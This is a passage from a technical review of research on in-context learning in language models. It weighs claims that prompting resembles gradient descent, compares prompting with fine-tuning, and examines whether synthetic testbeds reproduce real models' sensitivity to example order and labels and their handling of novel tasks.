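Here η is the size of the step. Shen and colleagues raise three objections to this as a description of a real model. The factor η/N is part of the fixed weights, yet it depends on N, the number of demonstrations, and becomes infinite when there are none. At LLaMA-7B's vector length of 4,096, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. GPT-J's in-context learning stayed about the same between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its weights kept changing, so the ability can't depend on one special set of weights.

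These objections count against the literal construction but not the general idea. Standard attention computes a weighted average, which could supply the 1/N. Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, and rotating all the vectors would fill the matrices with nonzero numbers without changing the computation. Many different weights can also implement the same algorithm. The argument about training is stronger, because the construction gives no reason to expect that predicting web text would lead to such weights.

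### In-context learning and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also tested the first claim directly. They took 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations from each of four classification datasets. For in-context learning, they put them in LLaMA-7B's prompt. For gradient descent, they fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes and then tested it without any in the prompt. In some runs they updated only one layer's value matrix, because earlier work suggested a hidden linear rule might be there.

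They compared the results on three metrics:

- Accuracy is the share of test items for which the correct label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
- Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two sets of predictions have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity measures how well the probabilities of the shared tokens agree, with a penalty for tokens that are not shared.

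If O is the set of shared tokens and p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of probabilities, the third metric is:

Σ p₁p₂ / √( Σ p₁² · Σ p₂² · (10 − |O|) )

The sums run over O, and the last factor becomes 1 if all ten tokens match. With six shared tokens in the same proportions, the score is 1/√4, or 0.5. The metric is lenient, since a single shared token gives 0.33.

In-context learning differed clearly from every version of gradient descent on all three metrics. For comparison, Shen and colleagues measured how much the in-context predictions changed when they reordered the demonstrations. Predictions from different orderings were still more similar to each other than to the fine-tuned model's predictions.

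Accuracy was similar with one demonstration, at least for the best version of gradient descent on each dataset, but in-context learning then generally improved faster. Fine-tuning needed far more data:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 42% | 69% |
| CB (textual entailment) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 36% | 65% |

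By their account, in-context learning did about as well with a few demonstrations as fine-tuning did with 512. However, RTE has only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model's 36% suggests that it often produced something other than a label, so its low score reflects trouble with the answer format as much as trouble learning the task.

The order test used eight AG News demonstrations in ten different orders. Shen and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each vocabulary token's probability across the orders, then combined the results. Order can't affect whole-batch gradient descent, but it can affect two common variants, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, when they use small batches. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either variant. GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave similar results.

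### Which kind of gradient descent

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that processing the examples one after another easily removes the conflict over order. The results for stochastic gradient descent and Adam suggest that it is not quite so easy. Their more important point is that "gradient descent" refers to two procedures with very different gradients. In the toy theory, a transformer updates a small linear function represented inside it, while fine-tuning updates the transformer's own weights.

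The LLaMA experiments are therefore good evidence that in-context learning doesn't behave like fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about a small hidden function. Shen and colleagues concede that they could not search every part of the model that might contain one. Their fine-tuned models also overlapped little with each other when the learning rate or training time differed. This makes the low overlap with in-context learning less striking, because gradient descent doesn't give one fixed set of predictions to match.

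Deutch and colleagues have better evidence against the fine-tuning version. Dai and colleagues had reported that demonstrations and fine-tuning change a real language model's internal vectors in similar directions. Deutch's group repeated the comparison and added an untrained model, which can't learn in context. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of the changes in attention output was about 0.09 for both models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A second measure, based on attention patterns, was 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one. Much of the apparent similarity therefore doesn't come from in-context learning.

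The difference in accuracy may also be smaller than the LLaMA results suggest. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on a different set of tasks:

| Examples | In-context learning | Fine-tuning with Adam | Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
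| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

In-context learning was more accurate with four examples, but fine-tuning caught up by 32 examples rather than 512. Neither similar accuracy nor a large accuracy gap reliably shows whether the two methods work the same way.

There is also a sense in which a prompt is exactly equivalent to a change in weights. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, prove this for models like Google's Gemma. Suppose that the feed-forward network in some layer receives the vector z without the prompt and z_C with it. Adding the following correction to its weight matrix W makes the first case give the same result as the second:

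ΔW = W (z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by z gives W z_C, and a further correction to the layer's output scale completes the match. But finding z_C requires running the model with the prompt, and one has to recompute the correction for every new token. The result holds for any prompt, including one that contains nothing to learn, so it doesn't show that the model learns from demonstrations by gradient descent.

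### Memorization and rules in Pythia

Niu and colleagues follow the advice to study real models, using ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and four Llama models. Their question is whether in-context learning repeats memorized text or applies general rules. Four of their six tasks consist of random tokens:

- continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt
- do the same when random tokens interrupt the sequence
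- return the token at a certain position in a list
- label a list according to which of several tokens it contains

The other two tasks involve knowledge from pretraining. One is to translate single words, and the other is to name a country's capital after the prompt has swapped it with another country's.

Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored 93% or more on plain copying, but the scores fell sharply when the task became harder. Pythia-12B did as follows:

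| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a ten-token pattern | 99.9% | 70.7% with ten random tokens inside the pattern |
| Return one token from a list of four | 90.1% for the last token | 22.4% for the second |
| Label a list by the token it contains | 99.4% | 66.9% with ten irrelevant tokens added |

A model that had inferred the rule "return the second token" should not do much worse than one that had inferred "return the last token". Picking one of the four tokens at random would score 25%, so Pythia-12B shows no sign of having learned the second-token rule. Llama-3.1-8B did better on the second position, at 40.0%, but scored 99.1% on the last.

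Niu and colleagues measured how much rare tokens hurt copying by using each token's number as a rough guide to its rarity, since the tokenizer usually assigns lower numbers to more common strings. In Pythia-12B, the correlation between a token's number and copying accuracy was −0.76. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens was largest about 1,000 steps into training, then shrank and leveled off by around step 20,000. The gap was similar at every model size, so they doubt that more training or larger models would remove it.

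They conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm. The first claim is well supported. The second is true of the model's behavior, but its attention heads might still apply a general copying rule to vectors for rare tokens that the model has barely learned to tell apart. In either case, the effect comes from the uneven word frequencies of real text, so a testbed where all tokens are about equally common can't reproduce it.

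### Copying or composing

Pythia is not a typical language model in one important respect, as the made-up-ending test of Yang and colleagues shows. A full prompt defines four endings and shows three of the four possible combinations:

| | one | many |
|---|---|---|
| small | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| big | zud-or-um | ? |

For the new word "wug", the copied answer is "wug-or-um" and the correct one "wug-or-nak". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't answer from memory. The main measure is:

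P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [ p(copied answer) + p(correct answer) ]

A score of 0.5 means that the two answers are equally probable. Of the 17 models, the six that copy scored at least 0.70 and the eight that compose scored at most 0.30. Yang and colleagues also checked how often the correct form was the most probable of the four combinations, and how often the model wrote it without being given any options. Five of the models show the range:

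| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Random ranking would put the correct form first 25% of the time. Pythia-12B does worse than that because it systematically favors the copy.

To find out which part of the prompt controls the answer, they blocked attention from the answer position to selected words. They measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the copied one. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the closest example's ending moved the margin from −2.1 to +2.6, so the model switched to the correct answer. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested word ("many" in the example) moved the margin from +8.9 to −1.5.

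This weakens the case for studying only ordinary pretraining. All these models learned from ordinary text, yet Pythia and Qwen3 give opposite answers to the same prompt. Ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to produce a single kind of in-context learning for a testbed to match, and a theory tested only on Pythia could easily fail on Qwen3.

### How the ability develops

OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, and Yang and colleagues used them to date each step:

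| Event in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens so far |
|---|---|
| Usually begins its answer with the new word | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 billion |
| The requested word gains more control than the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| The correct form ranks first more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
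| Writes the correct form on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

The model began responding mainly to the right part of the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before its accuracy passed chance, so tracking only accuracy would have missed this change. On a fresh set of prompts, accuracy passed chance slightly later, at 1.8 trillion tokens.

The long delay doesn't always occur. When the prompts used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B rose above chance at about 143 billion tokens, around the same time as the change in control. Of 17 training runs, seven ended above chance. Three runs, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, met all the criteria for the same order of events, while an older OLMo run switched back and forth between the two kinds of control as its accuracy rose.

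Pythia's models were trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B took to make the change, so they may copy partly because they had too little training. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE-1B-7B didn't make the change in 5 trillion tokens. Still, a small testbed model might resemble an early stage of a real model and differ greatly from the finished one.

### Training teaches the use of the prompt that it practices

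Checkpoints show when OLMo-2-7B changed but not why. To look for causes, Yang and colleagues took SmolLM2-1.7B after 2.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained copies on another billion tokens. For one copy, they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents. Like the test, these documents contain definitions of endings followed by prompts for combinations, but they use different words and endings. The text for other copies included real passages that define a term and use it later.

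| Additional text | P(copy) | Correct form written |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| With real passages containing definitions | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| With 3% synthetic documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |

After only 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, the model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. Reading definitions had no such effect, so the model apparently needed practice using them to answer questions.

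Yang and colleagues found that, in the smaller SmolLM2-360M, this practice did not have to include missing combinations. Documents in which every requested combination already appeared on another word worked about as well. The researchers also added a penalty for attention to the closest example in the ten heads that most favored the copied answer. This almost eliminated that attention, but the model still never wrote the correct form, so removing a tendency to copy is evidently not enough to create the ability to compose.

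The synthetic documents taught a narrow skill, however. It carried over to versions of the test with codes or Quechua noun endings, but no score on five other tasks changed by more than 3 points. This is weak evidence, because SmolLM2 did so poorly on those tasks. A better check trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of document, using low-rank adapters. Their rate of correct forms rose to between 91% and 100%, but they did not reliably improve on other tasks that involve combining rules. OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 points on SCAN, a test of following combinations of simple commands.

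By contrast, the exercises made from real documents raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up labels by 3.7 to 17.6 points but had no effect on the made-up-ending test. The synthetic documents lowered accuracy on SST-2 with swapped labels by 3.2 points. Following new labels and combining new endings both count as in-context learning, but practice at one didn't improve the other.

The most direct support for Shen and colleagues comes from Pythia-1.4B, which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the made-up-ending task to see whether control would again change well before accuracy rose. Control changed at step 20, but accuracy passed chance within the same 20 steps and 90% within 50, so the long intermediate stage was missing.

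The internal changes also differed between pretraining and fine-tuning. In the pretraining runs that succeeded, the closest example ended with at most 56% of its peak influence, and blocking the requested word changed the margin by 4.5 to 7.7. In fine-tuned Pythia, the requested word's effect grew from 2 to more than 20, while the closest example kept much of its influence. So a model trained for the task can give the right answers without developing like a pretrained model or giving the parts of the prompt the same relative weight.

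### The reply from testbed builders

Shen and colleagues accept that in-context learning is hard to study in large models, and they allow simpler setups as long as these stay close to the real case. Testbed builders can answer that the most important question is which features of the training text produce the ability, and that studying released models alone can't settle it.

The available checkpoints allow very few comparisons of training data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows nine models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia series, with about 20 checkpoints each. Only LLM360 offers two data mixtures within one family: Crystal was trained on more code and Amber on more natural language. If the two models used their prompts differently, it would be hard to say which of the many differences between code and prose caused this.

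Yang and colleagues got their clearest causal evidence by changing 3% of SmolLM2's data. This setup is itself an intermediate testbed. Chen and colleagues used the same approach when they damaged parallel structures in GPT-2's training text. The approach also takes little compute, as all the experiments on made-up endings took about 320 GPU-hours. Supporters of ordinary pretraining therefore need testbeds too, although theirs start from a real model and use mostly real text.

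This kind of testbed may use too little text to produce an effect. A billion tokens is only about 0.05% of what SmolLM2-1.7B had already seen, so the real passages with definitions may have failed to produce composition because there were too few of them. By comparison, OLMo-2-7B took hundreds of billions of tokens to change. The synthetic documents show that one kind of text is enough to produce composition, but they don't show that similar text produced it in OLMo-2-7B.

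Testbed builders can also point to a small model that developed much the same mechanism as real language models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class at the position of its label. For a new sentence, about 90 heads in later layers find and copy the labels whose recorded class matches. A signal that a label has repeated turns on this retrieval, and about two dozen other heads counteract a bias toward the most recent label.

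Gao and Gao then trained a small transformer from scratch, and it developed the same parts. This suggests that a mechanism found in a small model can also exist in a real language model, even if the two acquired it differently. But the signal that switches retrieval on appeared only when the training penalized retrieval, so a researcher who studied only a small model trained without that penalty would not have found it.

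## Whether testbed models react to labels and example order as real models do

Like real models given few-shot prompts, models trained on GINC are sensitive to example order and initially lose accuracy when demonstrations are added. The best results on labels come from a different testbed, a regression task with groups of tasks built into the training data. It is much less clear whether models trained on either testbed behave this way for the same reasons as real models.

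### Order sensitivity in GINC

Xie and colleagues modeled their order test on one that Zhao and colleagues ran on GPT-3. They drew ten sets of four demonstrations, all from one concept, and tested a transformer on each set in all 24 orders. Within a set, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points depending on the order. The upper end is close to the 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found.

On the film reviews that Zhao and colleagues used, guessing scores about 50%, so a 39-point gap covers most of the range between guessing and a perfect score. A similar gap in GINC covers less than half of that range, because guessing there scores about 2%.

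Real models also differ too much in their sensitivity to example order to give testbeds a clear target. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports that reordering three demonstrations changed accuracy by about 17 points in text classification and 12 points in generating sequences of API calls (requests to other software). The recent models that Li and colleagues tested varied less. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which covers text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation across orders was only about 11% of the average loss. Almost any degree of order sensitivity in a testbed would match some real model on some task, so such a match is weak evidence that the sensitivity has the same cause in both.

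### What could cause it

Poor training is one possible cause. The order test used the same undertrained four-layer transformer as the ablations, which had 60.2% accuracy on long prompts, compared with 81.2% for a 12-layer transformer and 84.7% for a 16-layer one. A model that has learned its corpus badly may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt. This could also partly explain why small GPT models were often less steady than large ones, but it would have little to do with hidden document structure.

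The corpus is another possible explanation. Crossing a delimiter takes two steps, one into it and one out, and GINC's entities stay the same at each step with probability at least 0.9. In training text, the entity is therefore the same on both sides of a delimiter at least 81% of the time. A model that has learned this will assign high probability to the test input having the same entity as the last demonstration. But the demonstrations in a prompt have random entities, so this prediction is usually wrong and could easily lead the model to the wrong answer.

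Real text also tends to stay on its subject, so the same cause could apply to GPT-3. This explanation predicts that errors will lean toward the last demonstration, like GPT-3's bias toward the last label. Examining the wrong answers could confirm this, which a spread in accuracy can't do.

The causal mask in GPT-style transformers, which stops each position from attending to later ones, may also contribute to order sensitivity. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that an attention-only transformer with this mask can't learn to undo a reordering of its input, though this becomes possible without the mask. Undoing the reordering is one way to make answers independent of order, but a model could also take a simple vote among the demonstrations, so the proof doesn't make order sensitivity unavoidable. Still, testbed models and released models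 share the mask, so they could share some order sensitivity even if they were trained on quite different data.

### Order in other testbeds

The toy regression task gives nearly the opposite result. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had almost no error after 40 examples in random order. The variance of a model's predictions across orders can't exceed its average squared error, so reordering the 40 examples must have had almost no effect on average. This is a mismatch with released models, although the evidence for it is the published error rather than a direct test of reordering.

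In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested a related case, in which the task changes partway through the prompt. They trained transformers on linear functions and on quadratic ones, which use the squares of the inputs. Test prompts had up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one. Error on the next quadratic point rose with the number of linear examples and fell with the number of quadratic ones. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, while those trained on a random mixture throughout recovered slowest.

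This interference isn't evidence of order sensitivity. No training sequence switched tasks, so a sensible learner would fit one function to all the examples, and the linear ones would spoil the fit in any order. A test of order sensitivity would have to shuffle the same linear and quadratic examples together. Those models recovered quickly because they had partly forgotten linear functions by the end of training. They did much worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear.

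The main experiments on richer artificial data did not test the effects of example order or labels, so they don't show whether these models react to either as real models do. Hahn and Goyal compare their models with real ones on eight properties, including the effects of prompt length and intermediate steps, but not order or random labels. Cowsik and colleagues measured accuracy at different numbers of demonstrations. These tests would be premature for models trained on TinyStories, because changes to the order or labels of demonstrations mean little until a model benefits from demonstrations.

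### When a few demonstrations are worse than none

In some GINC settings, few-shot accuracy starts below zero-shot accuracy but can recover as the prompt gets longer, as happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues demonstrate this with 12 concepts, a vocabulary of 100 and a transition temperature of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1. The lower temperature concentrates the probabilities, so each hidden state nearly always leads to the same next one.

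Xie and colleagues suggest that the unusual structure of a prompt with demonstrations interferes with the model's predictions at first. A test input on its own looks like ordinary training text, and when transitions are nearly deterministic, its few tokens provide a lot of information about the concept. Adding demonstrations joins examples in ways that almost never occur in training text.

The recovery is harder to explain. If each join outweighed the evidence in its demonstration, performance would keep falling as demonstrations were added. But the first demonstration has a harmful effect that later ones don't repeat. It puts a join right before the test input, which would otherwise open the text, and this makes the input's hidden state harder to infer. Later demonstrations add evidence about the concept without adding another join there, so performance would drop and then recover.

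Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, offer a different explanation, that the first few demonstrations make the model recognize the wrong task. They gave GPT-3.5 one demonstration of English-to-Korean translation, "What is the color of apple?" paired with its Korean version, followed by the query "What is the color of banana?" The model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow, because the demonstration looked enough like question answering for the model to take that as the task.

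Lin and Lee call the resulting rise in error "early ascent". They prove that it occurs in a regression testbed when the most misleading training task gives a larger error than the zero-shot prediction and the tasks within each training group are similar enough. In one simulation, error rose as the learner moved toward the wrong task and began to fall only after about 32 examples. Training sequences and prompts have the same layout in this testbed, so early ascent can occur without an unusual format.

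Either explanation could apply to GINC. Since its builders know all 12 concepts, they could compute the exact probability of each one after every demonstration. If a wrong concept is the most probable just when accuracy drops, Lin and Lee are right about GINC. If the right concept is the most probable throughout, the format is the more likely cause. The format explanation seems more plausible for GPT-3's result on LAMBADA, because the demonstrations have a fill-in-the-blank layout.

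Models trained on child-scale text have so far reproduced only the first half of this pattern. The larger model that Muckatira and colleagues trained lost accuracy with the first demonstration and hadn't recovered by the fourth.

### Why a regression model must depend on its labels

In the toy regression task, only the pairing of inputs with outputs reveals the function, because the inputs come from the same distribution whatever the weight vector w is:

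p(w | inputs) = p(w)

When the example outputs are random, even an ideal learner can only fall back on its prior, which here treats every direction of w as equally likely. Its best guess is therefore zero for every input. The contrast with the robustness to random labels that Min and colleagues found in language models results from the testbed's design and doesn't show that the transformer learned incorrectly.

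To tolerate random labels, a model needs a strong prior that favors a limited number of familiar tasks. Unless one task dominates that prior, the model also needs evidence other than the labels to identify the task. Language models plausibly have both the prior and the evidence.

### The Bayesian account of random labels

Sang Michael Xie and Sewon Min, who led the GINC and random-label papers, set out this account in a 2022 post for the Stanford AI Lab. They treat a prompt as four sources of evidence about the concept: the kind of input, the set of possible outputs, the format, and the pairing of inputs with outputs. Random labels remove only the pairing and add some noise. A model can still identify the concept if the remaining evidence is strong enough, and it then applies a pairing it learned in pretraining.

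Suppose a model is inferring whether its prompt is sentiment classification or some other kind of text in which the same label words appear at random, and the two are equally likely at the outset. The reviews, label words and layout make each demonstration 4 times more likely under sentiment classification. A right label has a probability of 0.9 under sentiment classification and 0.5 under the other kind of text, so it multiplies the odds of sentiment classification by a further 1.8. A wrong label has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so it multiplies those odds by 0.2.

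| Labels | Average factor per demonstration | Odds after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 7.2 | 370 million to 1 for sentiment |
| Half correct | 2.4 | 6,300 to 1 for sentiment |
| All wrong | 0.8 | 9 to 1 against sentiment |

The model still assigns the task a probability close to 1 when half of the labels are wrong, but not when all of them are. With all labels wrong, each demonstration would make a third concept, reversed sentiment, 9 times more likely relative to ordinary sentiment. Even if pretraining had made reversed sentiment a million times less likely, it would become the more likely of the two after seven demonstrations. If pretraining had given it zero probability, its probability would stay at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

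The account therefore covers both random and flipped labels, but it needs an assumption about how likely reversed concepts are in pretraining, which nobody can measure for a real model. Xie and Min mention a case that is difficult for this account. GPT-3 performed almost perfectly on an invented task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports, where the pairing clearly matters. They again suggest that concepts may have separate parts, which a model could recombine with an operation such as swapping labels.

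Recognition may not be the whole explanation. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that random labels worsened the log-likelihoods of real models' predictions. In the example above, odds of 6,300 to 1 would give nearly the same predictions as odds of 370 million to 1, so a clear loss of confidence suggests that the models also learn something from the pairs.

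### Recognition first, learning later

Lin and Lee's regression testbed allows both recognition and learning. Its training tasks fall into groups. Each group m has a typical weight vector wₘ and a typical region for its inputs, and each task varies a little around these. The inputs are therefore a clue to the task, just as film reviews are a clue to sentiment classification. After k examples, the ideal prediction for a new input x is:

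prediction = x · Σₘ πₘ vₘ

vₘ = (I + δ Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ (wₘ + δ Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ)

Here πₘ is the probability of group m given the examples, I is the identity matrix, and vₘ is the group's weight vector adjusted to the examples. The number δ is the variance of weight vectors within a group divided by the variance of the output noise.

Examples change the prediction by shifting probability toward the groups that fit them (task recognition) and by moving each vₘ away from its typical value (task learning). If tasks within a group are very similar, δ is small and task learning is slow. For example, if every input is the number 1 and δ = 0.01, the weight has moved 9% of the way from its typical value to the one in the prompt after 10 examples, 50% after 100 and 91% after 1,000. Task recognition may be complete within the first 10 examples.

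This leads to a prediction about wrong labels. At first they should help, provided that they still point to the nearest familiar task. Later they should do harm, as the learner starts to fit them. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with demonstrations of a consistently altered form of addition:

| Demonstrations | Answers matching ordinary addition | Answers matching altered addition |
|---|---|---|
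| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Two demonstrations of an altered addition rule made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition, while 16 made it follow the altered rule. When the random-label experiment of Min and colleagues was repeated with models that accept longer prompts, using more than 32 demonstrations, the error rate eventually began to rise. It did so after far fewer demonstrations than with correct labels. Robustness to random labels is thus partly a result of short prompts, and a testbed should reproduce the whole error curve rather than only the small drop in performance at 16 demonstrations.

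This is the best match between a testbed and real models on labels, because the theory predicted a pattern that earlier experiments had not found. But the match doesn't show that language models resemble mixtures of regression tasks. Hahn and Goyal's theory also implies that prompts with natural pairings work sooner, while a strong enough predictor can eventually learn unnatural ones. They can't test this on their own corpus, because its prompts are all equally natural.

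Lin and Lee's testbed also has a clear weakness, which is that an ideal learner in it is not sensitive to example order. The examples enter both the formula and the group probabilities only through sums, so reordering them changes nothing. A transformer trained on this testbed might be sensitive to order, but only because it departs from the ideal learner.

### Conflicting demonstrations in synthetic and fine-tuned models

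Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small transformers, with 0.3 to 7.5 million parameters, on tasks where a model can either store the rule in its weights or read it from the prompt. The tasks were bit operations, string operations, arithmetic modulo 10 and the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount. They trained separate models with different numbers of demonstrations per prompt and tested each with the number it had trained on.

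Test demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. For negation, which flips each bit, the wrong demonstrations left the bits unchanged. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the model relies on the demonstrations.

In the largest model, the gap grew steadily with the number of training demonstrations for bit and string operations. It didn't change for arithmetic, and for the cipher it changed only at the longest context. Uzunoglu and colleagues think that training with more demonstrations makes a model more dependent on them when reading the rule from the prompt is easier than learning it. Their evidence is that the average size of the training gradients fell with more demonstrations only on the two tasks where reliance grew. This is suggestive at best, because they tested only four tasks.

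The gap also doesn't show whether a model followed the wrong rule or just failed to find a rule. On bit and string operations, accuracy with wrong demonstrations approached chance. But a model that fully followed the wrong rule for negation would score 0%, far below chance. Counting the answers that match the wrong rule, as Lin and Lee did for GPT-4, would show which had happened.

The Qwen3 models that Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned behaved only partly like the synthetic models. In both, training with useful material in the prompt can make a model more vulnerable to misleading material later. But the Qwen3 prompts contained documents rather than demonstrations, and the documents varied in relevance but not in number. The effect also appeared at every Qwen3 size, whereas two of the four synthetic tasks showed little or none. The Qwen3 results therefore support the general idea but can't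 confirm the synthetic result about conflicting demonstrations. A closer comparison would fine-tune Qwen3 on the same four tasks with the same demonstrations.

Fine-tuning only the attention heads made the smaller Qwen3 models more vulnerable to conflicting documents, while fine-tuning only the feed-forward networks made them less vulnerable. The synthetic models could be tested by restricting training to the same parts. If the effects matched, that would be better evidence of a shared cause than two gaps of similar size.

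### An experiment to find the cause

The most useful experiment would be to make the same change to GINC and to real text, then check whether it has the same effect on models trained on each. To study example order, one could shuffle the stretches between delimiters in each GINC document, so that the same entity no longer tends to continue across a delimiter, and shuffle the paragraphs and list items within each web document. One could then train models on the original and shuffled versions of both corpora and run the 24-order test on all of them.

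The models would have to be large enough and trained for long enough to rule out poor training as the cause. For GINC, a program could also compute the exact Bayesian answer to every prompt. Any effect of example order on those answers must come from the corpus, and any additional effect on the transformer's answers must come from its training or architecture.

A second comparison would change the architecture and keep the corpus. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a transformer in which all the examples in the context can attend to each other, which requires recomputing attention whenever an example is added. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) tests a version without position information, in which each input and its output share one token. Either design would need some adaptation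 for demonstrations of several tokens, because the tokens within each demonstration have to stay in order.

The same GINC models could be used to test the effect of labels. The last token of each demonstration serves as its label, so one could replace it with a random token or with the token that another concept makes most likely, which is the closest GINC can come to flipped labels. If the Bayesian account is right, accuracy should fall much less with ten-token demonstrations than with three-token ones, because nine tokens rather than two still carry evidence about the original concept. One could run a matching test on real models with long and short film reviews.

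If shuffling reduced order sensitivity in both GINC and text-trained models, and longer inputs protected both against wrong labels, the resemblance would be unlikely to be a coincidence. If shuffling reduced order sensitivity only in GINC models, the original match would most likely come from the shared architecture or an undertrained model.

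## Whether in-context learning reaches tasks absent from training

Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations can teach a language model a new task or only help it select one it was trained on. A testbed with a fixed list of tasks, such as GINC with its five concepts, has the right mechanism on a smaller scale if real models only select, but it lacks the ability that most needs explaining if they can also learn new tasks. Some of the apparent conflict between studies arises because they use "new" to mean quite different things.

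### Three ways for a task to be new

Suppose a model's training text contains many words in a simple cipher that moves every letter forward in the alphabet by the same number of places, from 1 to 10. The text also contains words spelled backward. A prompt could then demonstrate a task with a new parameter, a new combination of known operations, or a rule from a new family:

| What is new | Task in the prompt | "cat" becomes |
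|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Move every letter forward by 12 | omf |
| Combination | Move every letter forward by 1, then spell the word backward | ubd |
| Family | Move each letter forward by the alphabet position of the letter before it | cdu |

A model that had stored ten separate ciphers would fail on all three new ones. If it had learned to shift letters by any number, it could work out the shift of 12 from a single demonstration. To get "ubd", it would also have to combine shifting and reversal, which it had only seen separately. No shift, with or without reversal, produces the last cipher.

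The boundaries depend on what else the model has learned. If other text had taught it to treat letters as numbers and add them, the last cipher would only be a new combination.

### New transition matrices in GINC

Xie and colleagues tested their four-layer transformer on prompts from five random concepts outside the training family, and its accuracy did not improve with more demonstrations. A concept in GINC is a table of transition probabilities between ten properties, so these tasks differed from the training tasks only in those probabilities.

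The longest GINC prompts contain enough information to do better. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens, a prompt contains 576 transitions within demonstrations, or about 58 from each property. A learner that already had the mapping between tokens and properties could estimate much of a new table from these transitions.

The model most likely fails because five tables are too few for it to learn how tables vary. On linear regression, Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer handles new vectors from the same distribution once the number of training vectors passes a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Repeating the GINC test after training on thousands of random tables would show whether too little variety is the cause.

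### New kinds of function

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested new families. They followed the toy regression task, with inputs of 20 numbers, and trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on different kinds of function:

- linear functions
- quadratic functions, which square each input number before weighting it
- small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values

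Each model had almost no error on new functions of the kind it was trained on. On the other kinds, its error approached that of a simple comparison model, which was fitted to the same demonstrations by gradient descent and could express only functions of the training kind. For example, the transformer trained on linear functions fitted a linear rule to quadratic data.

A peak in the error curves supports this reading. The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions made especially large errors on other functions when given exactly 20 demonstrations. Linear fitting is known to produce such a peak. A linear rule with 20 weights can fit 20 examples perfectly, but if the data don't follow such a rule, the fit often requires very large weights, which make the prediction for the next input very inaccurate. A transformer that had switched to the correct kind of function would not be expected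 to show this peak.

However, the quadratic test is harsh, because a transformer that fits linear rules can't make even partial progress on it. For inputs spread symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, so the best linear rule for one of these quadratic functions always predicts zero. On the ReLU networks, a linear rule can account for about half of the average squared output, so a model could do moderately well without learning anything beyond linear functions.

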